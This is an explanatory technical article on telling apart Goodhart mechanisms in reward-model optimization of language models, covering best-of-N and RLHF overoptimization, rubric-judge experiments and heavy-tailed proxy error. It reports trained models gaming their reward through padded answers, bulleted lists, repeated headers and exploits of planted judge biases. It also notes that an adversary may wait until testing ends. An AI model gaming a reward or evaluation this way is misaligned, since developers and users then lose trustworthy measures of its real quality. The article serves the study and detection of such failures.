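# Diagnosing Which Goodhart Mechanism Is at Work in a Deployed Optimizer

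## The four mechanisms and what each should look like from outside

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop working once people optimize for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace the modern wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 text by Keith Hoskin. The law applies to school tests and sales targets, and also to AI systems, because developers train and select them by maximizing a score.

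A score can diverge from what it stands for in several ways, and each needs a different repair. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which builds on an earlier list by Garrabrant, describes four mechanisms: noise in the measure, a shift into conditions where the old relation no longer holds, a correlation that was never causal in the right way, and an agent who exploits the measure. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the fourth category, "adversarial," is too broad to be of much use, but Gao and colleagues, among others, have applied the division to AI training.

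A system's operators usually see only that its score has risen further than the thing they care about. They may be able to diagnose the mechanism by changing the conditions, because the four mechanisms respond differently.

### The running example: a reward model

Suppose a company wants its chat assistant to give good answers. It can't pay people to judge millions of them, so it trains a reward model. Raters choose the better of two answers to the same question, and a neural network learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which the chance that raters prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and if one answer leads by a point, its chance is about 73 percent. The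 quality of the answers is the goal, and the score is the proxy, the measure that the company optimizes in place of the goal.

The optimizer is whatever pushes the score up. The simplest kind is best-of-N, in which the language model writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, while reinforcement learning adjusts it over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more likely.

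Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far either method has moved the outputs from those of the starting model. It is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the optimized model divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for N = 16 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000. Reinforcement learning reached much higher values in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Developers often limit the divergence by subtracting a multiple of it, called a KL penalty, from the reward.

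To find out whether higher scores mean better answers, the company needs a gold measure, a more trusted measure of the goal that is kept out of the optimization and used only as a check. It might be careful grading by experts, and in many experiments it is a much larger reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses "gold reward" to mean the true quality itself, but a gold measure can differ from true quality. Human judges may approve of something that only looks like what they wanted. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. So a gap between the proxy and the gold measure is only indirect evidence about the goal.

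### Noise in the score

Suppose the score M equals the true quality G plus a random error X that averages zero, so that M = G + X. The score is right on average across all answers but too high on average across the winning ones, because selecting for a high M selects for lucky errors along with quality. This is noise-driven divergence, known in the literature as regressional. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically exceeds what the item is worth.

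Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality G and noise X, which are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the answer scores 3, its expected quality is 1.5, because G and X have the same distribution and so each contributes half the score on average. More generally, when both means are zero, the expected quality is the score times Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)), a special case of a formula that Gao and colleagues prove. For the same score of 3, the expected quality would fall to 0.75 if the noise had variance 3 and rise to 2.4 if it had variance 0.25.

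The company expects a quality of 3 but gets 1.5, which is also less than it could have had by selecting by true quality. About one answer in 59 scores 3 or more, and an answer at that rank by true quality would have a quality of about 2.1.

Halving every score removes the disappointment, because the forecast is then right on average, but it leaves the answers in the same order, so best-of-N still picks the same one. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) recommend a correction of this kind, a Bayes estimate, which pulls each score toward the typical value to allow for its noise. Sometimes the correction also improves the choice. In one of their examples, quality has variance 1 and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. An answer that scores 11 then almost surely has quality 1, and an answer that scores −8 almost surely has quality 2. Ranking by the Bayes estimate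 corrects the raw score's mistake of putting the worse answer first.

When noise is the mechanism, high scores should fall on remeasurement. If a second scorer with independent errors grades the answers that scored 3, they will average 1.5. If the company selects on the mean of four such scorers, a score of 3 will imply a quality of 2.4. With well-behaved noise like this, harder selection always improves the expected answer, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues use this as a diagnostic. Their gold measure rose and then fell as optimization went on, so either the noise broke their assumptions (a heavy tail, where very large errors are not very rare, would do this) or another mechanism was at work.

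Remeasurement depends on independent errors. Running the same reward model twice on the same answer gives the same score. Training several reward models helps up to a point, and Afrin and Shihab (2026) calculate this limit in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If J scorers have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is a single scorer's error variance multiplied by 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J. At a correlation of 0.5, five scorers reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of scorers reduces it more than two independent ones would.

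The size of the shared error also cannot be determined from the scores. If an answer's true quality were higher by any amount and every scorer's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. Afrin and Shihab use this to prove that agreement among scorers cannot rule out a common error without an outside anchor or further assumptions. A noisy anchor creates another problem, because its noise looks just like an error that all the scorers share. They therefore propose using two anchors, preferably of different kinds, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge.

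### Unfamiliar territory

Extremal divergence arises when optimization reaches cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with answer length. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the raters' data. The reward model then scores longer answers higher without limit, although extra length stops helping somewhere beyond the data.

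Manheim and Garrabrant separate two forms. In one, the measure is too simple. Someone fits a straight line to a curved relation because the curvature is tiny over the range they observed. Suppose an answer of L hundred words is worth L − 0.1L², and raters saw no answers longer than 100 words. Over that range, a reward model that scores each answer as L is off by at most 0.1. But it gives a score of 5 to a 500-word answer worth 2.5, and a score of 10 to a 1,000-word answer worth nothing.

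The other form is a change of regime. The measure is correct wherever anybody checked it, but its relation to the goal changes at some boundary: G = M + x up to a value a, and G = M + y beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limits. Raters who stop reading after the first page would put the same kind of break into a reward model, since only mistakes on that page would lower the score. The difference between the two forms matters to whoever has to repair the measure, because better modeling of ordinary cases could in principle have caught the curve, while data from one side of a boundary may not show what happens on the other.

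An example from Garrabrant shows how thoroughly this can undo a good proxy. The proxy and goal are correlated normal variables, but every point outside a circle around the origin is removed. If both have a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.8 and the radius is 3, the cut removes only about 3 percent of the points and barely changes the correlation among the rest. Mild selection works well: the average goal value is 0.8 at a proxy value of 1 and about 1.4 at a proxy value of 2. But the goal value can't exceed 0.77 at a proxy value of 2.9, or 0.24 at 2.99. Hard enough selection on the proxy ends at the edge of the circle, with a goal value near zero. Without the cut, the same selection would have kept raising the average goal value.

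An observer should see a gap between the proxy and the gold measure that opens only past the familiar range. Plotting that gap against distance from the data used to build the reward model should show where it starts. The effect of noise is present from the start of selection, whereas an extremal failure may give no sign under weak optimization, so a clean pilot run at low pressure can be very weak evidence that stronger optimization is safe. Demski and Garrabrant find this form especially worrying because the change can be sharp, with little or no warning.

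### A correlation that was never causal

Causal divergence is the gap between proxy and goal that results when something raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella around to make it rain. Answer length can cause the same problem in a reward model. Long answers may be better than short ones even if length itself does not improve them. Gao and colleagues suggest informativeness as a common cause, since a writer with more to say writes a longer and more useful answer. A reward model that learns from such answers may come to use length as a sign of quality, and padding an answer then raises its score without making it better.

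Manheim and Garrabrant describe several such routes. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill acts on a shared cause of the marks in two different tests, which weakens the correlation between those marks. Someone can also act on an intermediate step between goal and measure. In the running example, that step might be the raters' impression of an answer, which both good content and a confident tone improve. Or someone can set the measure directly, as a teacher does by changing the grades. All of this can happen even when the person understands the original relation. A company may know precisely how wind speed varies across a region and still disrupt that pattern by building so many windmills that the wind drops.

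The characteristic sign of causal divergence is that the gap between score and quality depends on how the high scores were produced. Among answers the model wrote in the ordinary way, the long ones will be better than the short ones, because length that arises naturally still comes with more content. Artificially lengthening short answers raises the score without improving quality. This intervention bypasses the common cause of length and quality, which sampling leaves in place, so a gap that appears only under intervention is causal. Best-of-N with a modest N is close to pure sampling, since the language model could have written any of the candidates in ordinary use. Reinforcement learning can act as an intervention by teaching the model to pad its answers.

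The test has a weakness. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the same mistake about causes can also do harm under selection alone, where it takes the form of extra noise or an extremal failure. Gao and colleagues expect that causal divergence would have behaved much like noise in their own experiments, so a plot of score against gold measure would not have distinguished the two. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as lengthening an answer and checking the effect. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example of both extremal and causal divergence, so if an assistant starts to write overlong answers, either could be the cause.

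### An agent on the other side

Unlike the mechanisms so far, adversarial divergence requires an agent with its own aims who exploits the fact that somebody will select on the proxy. Suppose the company buys sample answers from outside writers and pays by reward-model score. A writer who discovers that bulleted lists score well will write bulleted lists.

That is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The measurer creates the incentive, and the agent finds an easier way to earn the reward. In their other form, nobody offers the agent a reward. The regulator's measure is M = G + X, with X centered on zero, and the agent has its own goal A. Before the regulator acts, the agent favors states in which the product A·X is large, meaning A and X are both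 high or both well below zero. Over all states the product has no correlation with A, so this preference doesn't appear to serve the agent's goal. When the regulator then selects for high M, it also selects for high X. This removes the states where A and X are both low and leaves those where both are high, so the regulator's selection gives the agent the high A it wanted.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a real example from electricity markets. An owner of power plants who knows the market's pricing rule can time maintenance to move prices, as Enron legally did.

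Adversarial error should depend on what the agent knows about the measure. Publishing the scoring rule should widen the gap between the measure and the goal, and changing the rule without telling the agent should narrow it, at least until the agent catches on. Plain noise stays the same whatever anyone knows. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why a trial run that shows no problems is weak evidence here too. An adversary would rather wait until testing is over, and adversaries that arise from the system's own optimization appear only once that optimization is powerful.

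Whether a language model in training can itself be such an agent depends on the model. Gao and colleagues set the possibility aside in 2022 because their GPT-3-generation models were too weak for adversarial strategies. That judgment does not carry over to present-day agents.

### Remedies, and one that missed its target

The remedy for noise is to measure more accurately and adjust the winning score downward. Selecting less hard would not help, because the highest-scoring answer still has the highest expected true value when the noise is well behaved.

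The remedy for extremal divergence is to optimize less hard. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, which means picking at random from the top fraction f of a distribution of options that there is reason to trust. If the average error over that distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for a pick from the top tenth and 1 for a pick from the top hundredth. Someone still has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate c, and it is not obvious how.

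Khalaf and colleagues call their version of restraint hedging. They prove that for best-of-N and some related methods, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as selection pressure increases or changes direction exactly once. Their algorithm searches for that turning point. A KL penalty serves the same purpose during training, but it has a limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, shows that if the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

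Correcting causal divergence requires finding out what produces quality and rewarding that. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes how to do this with constructed training data. A language model generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one attribute that matters, and the answer that is better in that respect is labeled as preferred. Other pairs are matched with a question that neither answer addresses, and are labeled "tie". These ties should teach the reward model to give no credit for features such as bullet points unless the content fits the question. Corrections of this general kind can overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that several recent reward models now penalize long answers, after their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

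The common advice against an adversary is to keep the measure secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that disclosure can make a metric easier to game, but that outsiders cannot properly examine a system, for bias among other things, without knowing what it optimizes. Secrecy also becomes less effective if the agent sees its own scores and can experiment. Demski and Garrabrant propose a partial fix for each of the other mechanisms but treat the adversarial mechanism as an open problem.

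A wrong diagnosis can waste a good remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, trained sets of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and combined the scores, which is a remedy for errors that differ from one model to the next. It helped in best-of-N summarization, where a larger reward model scored the ensemble's choice higher than the unoptimized model's summary 90 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for the average single reward model's choice.

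After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, however, roughly half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble gave high scores to these features, so averaging the scores did not cancel the error.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer an extremal explanation, that training pushed the outputs into a region where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. The lists fit this explanation well because they were about as common among the answers raters rejected as among those they preferred, so the data held no obvious correlation between lists and preference for the models to learn. The long summaries are harder to classify. Raters had preferred slightly longer ones, so a causal explanation, in which length merely accompanies quality, is just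 as plausible. To tell which is right, someone would have had to pad a summary and score it again. More reward models of the same kind would not have fixed either problem.

### Several mechanisms at once

The four forms often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, and the adversarial one always works through one of the others. Suppose one writer who sells answers to the company submits a hundred variants of the same answer and keeps the luckiest, which makes the noise worse. Another pads answers, which is a causal route. A third writes at lengths the raters never saw, where the reward model extrapolates badly. All three would respond to a change in what they know about the score, so that test would reveal an agent at work but not which weakness it uses. The diagnosis also has to identify the weakness, because the company may need one repair for the agent and another for the weakness.

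Manheim writes that agents can stumble into these failures as well as exploit them on purpose, and a padded answer looks the same in both cases. He also describes what he calls accidental steering, where several agents each push a system by an amount that would be harmless alone but together push it past the point where the measure fails. Something similar could happen inside one company. Suppose one team trains the assistant against a reward model and stops while the outputs are still similar to those the raters covered. Another team then applies best-of-N with the same reward model. Each step may pass its own check, but together they may move the outputs well outside the range the raters covered.

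The mixture of mechanisms also changes as optimization gets stronger. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that they tend to appear in a rough order: noise first, then causal, extremal and adversarial divergence. If that is right, a diagnosis holds only for the amount of optimization tested. A company that finds only noise at N = 16 has learned little about N = 1,000, and even less about reinforcement learning.

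## A reward model checked against a gold standard

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first serious attempt to infer the mechanisms from the shape of a curve. Their GPT-3-generation models are long out of date, but researchers still copy the experiment, and it shows how much of a diagnosis can rest on assumption.

### A large model in place of the raters

Measuring how quality changes as optimization gets stronger requires judging answers at every stage, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, they labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a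 language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

In this set-up the gold model's score is the goal by definition, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between what raters choose and what people want. The labels also contain no random error, because the gold model always labels a given pair the same way. Any noise in the proxies therefore came from fitting a limited network to limited data, and more consistent raters could not have reduced it.

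### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the average gain in gold score, measured in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying various forms, not by deriving them. But they tested the best-of-N formula fairly, choosing it from data up to N = 1,000 and then checking it on a run up to N = 60,000.

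The best-of-N curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 and an N of about 1,400. The gain there is 1.25, but N = 16 already gives 0.99. Past the peak, the gain falls slowly as N increases, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. The gain is still 1.16 at N = 60,000 and would not return to zero until about 200 billion answers per question.

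For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd, and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so knowing that a KL limit is safe for one method is little help in setting one for the other. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near there.

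These curves are averages over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. At N = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

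### From coefficients to mechanisms

The proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and α to noise, and the β term mostly to extremal divergence. If the proxy score in the example above rises by 1.6 for each unit of d, then at the peak of the gold curve it has gained 4.0 and the gold score has gained 1.25. Under this interpretation, 1.5 of the 2.75 shortfall comes from noise (0.6 × 2.5) and 1.25 from extremal divergence (0.2 × 2.5²).

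Only one step in the argument is a test. The fall in the gold score rules out ordinary normal noise as the only cause, though not heavy-tailed noise. With normal noise, as explained earlier, harder selection always raises expected quality. More noise flattens the line that relates quality to score, but the line can't slope downward because its slope is a ratio of variances.

Gao and colleagues reached the extremal explanation by eliminating the others, two of them without a test. They assumed that their models were too weak for adversarial divergence, though they warned that the formulas might break down once models could manipulate a proxy. They also assumed that causal divergence would look like noise. This second assumption is shakier because it holds only if the misleading feature does no harm. If padding pushes useful content out of an answer, quality falls as padding increases, and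 the curve bends downward even for answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

One of their findings does support the extremal explanation. β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models got larger, which they interpret as growing robustness. But a larger model may also rely less on superficial features such as length, which would be a causal improvement.

The noise estimate has its own difficulty because a slope depends on the units of the score. A proxy whose scores were exactly twice the gold scores would have twice the slope and still pick the same answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that best-of-N can't reduce quality under a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy on validation data before comparing slopes, and anyone who skips that step may mistake a difference in units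 for noise. Even after rescaling, a straight line fitted their proxy scores poorly, so the amount of noise remains uncertain.

Part of the bend may also come simply from too little data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. This is very slow growth: going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. (For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well.)

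Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n such answers lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Extra optimization therefore stops helping once the KL divergence passes roughly log M, and they recommend setting the KL limit accordingly. In their model, a proxy that makes the best use of its labels is right on average, so the gold score levels off but never falls. Limited data can thus explain why the curve flattens, which would count toward β in the formulas of Gao and colleagues, but the decline must have some other cause.

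### Retraining as a diagnostic treatment

Developers often retrain the reward model in rounds, using fresh comparisons of the latest model's answers. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and all k together give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

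Retraining adds βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds, and leaves the α term unchanged. The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances for each round sum to the total distance.

If this is right, a company could diagnose the mechanism by retraining its reward model on the assistant's current answers and measuring how much of the gap closes. The part that closes would be due to extremal Goodhart, and the rest to noise or something that behaves like it.

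*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains became small after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

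The formula predicts the remaining gap, but the experiment was not a strict test of it. Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they restarted each round from the original model. When they continued from the previous round's model, as the formula assumes, the model failed to recover from its earlier over-optimization. Their rounds were also full-length training runs, whereas the formula describes a single run divided into short stages.

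Retraining also usually adds data as well as covering new kinds of answers. The amount of data matters by itself. In the 2022 experiments, four times as many comparisons produced a much better reward model, while four passes over the same comparisons did nothing. Wolf and colleagues likewise did best when they pooled the comparisons from all rounds. But using only the newest comparisons, which kept the amount of data fixed, still worked much better than a single round, so it also matters where the comparisons come from.

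Retraining on fresh comparisons is less useful for separating extremal from causal divergence. If an assistant has learned to pad its answers, the fresh comparisons will include padded answers, and raters will mark some of them down. The new reward model can then learn that padding is worthless. Retraining would therefore help with this case of causal divergence, even though Gao and colleagues group causal divergence with noise, which would imply that it doesn't.

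A more careful version of the test would train two new reward models on equal numbers of extra comparisons, one using the original model's answers and the other using the current model's. If both sets of comparisons helped equally, the old reward model probably just needed more data. If only the second set helped, the problem would lie in the answers that optimization has produced, and the company would still have to find out whether those answers are unfamiliar or merely padded.

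### Watching both scores during training

More recent studies compare the two scores during training. To score answers to open-ended questions, many developers now use a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and a language model judge that decides which criteria an answer meets. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to a separate set of questions with both the judge that supplied the training reward and a stronger judge from another company.

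On the medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The stronger judge may just be stricter, so the size of the gap proves little. Yang and colleagues look at whether each curve rises or falls. Being too strict by a fixed amount would lower a judge's whole curve without moving its peak, so it couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that a gold judge whose errors change along with the answers could produce this pattern, so they also examined the answers and found that the late ones consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

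Their remedy was to leave a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step, so that no single shortcut raises the reward every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, but raised the best score at any point in training by only 0.3 and 2.3 points. A smaller β would have the same kind of effect, because the β term matters more the further training goes. But random omission gives the judge no new information about unfamiliar answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that it works by making shortcuts unreliable, though they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. If they are right, at least part of the decline was not extremal.

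Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the training judge with a panel of three leading models. At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint that all three models rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions. With a strong one, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

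A rising share fits extremal divergence, but it would also appear if the model had run out of real improvements, because lucky errors would then make up more of the new credits. The types of mistake are more informative. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by type, such as crediting an answer that makes only one of two required points, and the mix hardly changed during training. If training had produced answers unfamiliar to the judge, new kinds of mistake would probably have become more common. It seems more likely that the model learned to exploit weaknesses the judge had from the start, although the six categories may be too broad to show a change.

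### Correlation as an alarm

A simpler alarm is the running correlation between proxy and gold scores over the most recent answers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested it in *Better Call Reward* on a model they trained on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded only the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer, but they also recorded correctness. Accuracy fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent, almost entirely because the model stopped giving a final answer in the required form. The running correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020.

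The mechanism is known here because Sahoo and Shenk built it in. Extra jargon and length don't make a legal answer correct, so the divergence is causal. But it still did harm. Answers grew until they filled the limit of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the required answer line at the end no longer fitted. The model may also have learned to avoid committing itself, but Sahoo and Shenk can't tell without repeating the evaluation with a higher limit. They also trained only one model. In either case, a causal fault produced the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues attributed to extremal divergence.

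The correlation was near zero throughout, which is a bad sign, so in that sense the alarm worked. But an alarm set to detect a drop would have missed the problem. The window also held only 128 answers, so the correlation could easily differ by chance from its true value by 0.17.

The choice of gold score also understated the collapse. Sahoo and Shenk gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Their published rates imply that the average score fell only from about 0.10 before training to about 0.035 after, because the drop in wrong answers offset most of the drop in correct ones. They also propose an alarm that treats the first tenth of training as a healthy baseline, but on a smaller test set, accuracy had already fallen from 50 to 33 percent within that period.

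A high correlation measured only once is not much reassurance either. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) discusses a common definition that counts a proxy as correlated with the goal if the correlation holds on the outputs of some reference model. On other outputs, the proxy and the goal can differ without limit, and optimization may lead to those outputs. So the company has to recalculate the correlation on current answers. It should also check the highest-scoring answers separately, because the overall correlation can stay high while the proxy fails among them, as in Garrabrant's circle example.

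### What a company can do without a gold model

Few companies have a measure they can treat as the goal, but they can do much of this with a stronger judge. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. That is too expensive for grading every training answer but affordable for a few hundred at regular intervals. A judge from a different model family is preferable, though training may still produce answers that both judges overrate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a case in which the gold judge also overrated the trained model's outputs.

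For best-of-N, one calibration sample may be enough to find the best N. Khalaf and colleagues score a set of answers with both the proxy and a trusted measure, and convert the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1. The winner of best-of-N falls at percentile u with density N·u^(N−1). Weighting the trusted scores by this density gives the expected quality for any N, so the company doesn't have to generate more answers. The sample has to be large because for N = 100, half of the weight falls on the top 0.7 percent of answers, or about seven in a sample of a thousand.

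Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that needs no second judge. They show the rubric to the model being trained, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and compare how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference shrinks as the model learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. In all four training runs, this measure followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 training steps of the panel's. The training judge's score didn't show when the panel's score was best, because it kept rising until the end of training or nearly the end.

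A company can use this check to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which mechanism is at work. The check may also become less reliable with use. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that metrics come under optimization pressure when developers use them to decide when to stop training. A company also selects on a metric when it tries many training runs and keeps the one with the best value.

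Before relying on any of these alarms, the company could test them on a fault it has planted. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers give the judge a known bias and watch whether the model learns to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes such experiments, in which models began to exploit six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. If no alarm goes off in a short test, the model may simply not have found the fault yet.

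## Best-of-N selection and the tail of the proxy's error

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in their gold score mostly to extremal divergence, partly because ordinary, normally distributed noise could not have caused it, but other kinds of noise could have. Best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring answer, so its result depends on the errors at the very top of the score range, where two proxies that are equally accurate on average can behave quite differently. If very large errors are not rare enough, or if errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, the returned answer can get worse as N grows, even though every answer is of a familiar kind.

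### Light and heavy tails

Suppose half of the answers to a question are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), and each answer's score is its quality plus an independent random error. An answer that scores 5 is either a good answer with an error of 4 or a bad answer with an error of 5. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is good, for three kinds of error.

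| Score | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, each further unit of error is less likely than the last by a growing factor, so a very high score almost certainly means the answer is good. The Laplace distribution is a two-sided exponential, in which each further unit is less likely by the same factor, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds no information. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom resembles a normal distribution near the middle but produces extreme errors much more often. An error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is hardly any evidence that the answer is good.

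An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws, log-normal distributions and Student's t are heavy-tailed. The normal and Laplace distributions are light-tailed, though the Laplace only barely.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove general versions of this. They consider keeping only answers that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and sufficiently light-tailed, the expected quality of the remaining answers rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail and quality a much lighter one, the expected quality returns to that of an unselected answer.

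Their result on KL penalties, mentioned earlier, comes from the same property. To raise the average reward by at least 10, training only has to make rewards above some high level t occur with probability 10/t. If they originally occurred with probability 1/t³, this change requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and only 0.0024 for t = 100,000. The required divergence falls as t increases, whereas with a normal tail it would rise.

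El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether a higher score still goes with higher quality among the top fraction of scores. If quality and error are both normal, the correlation within the top group approaches zero extremely slowly, and expected quality keeps rising. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation becomes exactly zero at some point and quality levels off. With a power-law error, the correlation turns negative.

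When the proxy's error follows a power law, errors that pass a higher cutoff overshoot it by more on average. Suppose the density of the error falls as 1/x^3.5 and only answers with scores of at least 2 remain. A worthless answer, with a true value of 0, needs an error of at least 2 to remain, and it will overshoot by 1.33 on average. A perfect answer, with a true value of 1, needs an error of only 1 and overshoots by 0.67. The remaining worthless answers therefore average a score of 3.33 and the perfect ones 2.67, so within this group a higher score suggests a worse answer.

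El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough threshold from the bounded case. If the overall correlation between score and quality is ρ, selection can start to do harm once the selected fraction falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1). For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14 percent, or an N of about 7. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures depend on quality being bounded. In one example where quality also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error's, the harm began only around the top one in four million, while the rule would have given one in 256. If quality has the heavier tail, the score becomes more reliable under harder selection. So whether a heavy-tailed error is dangerous depends on the spread of quality among the answers the model can write.

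### When the error depends on quality

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of quality. This is probably false for a reward model, since a subtly wrong answer may be easier to misjudge than a plainly correct one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet selection drives expected quality down without limit. In their construction, the worst answers have the thickest error tail, so most of the highest scores go to them.

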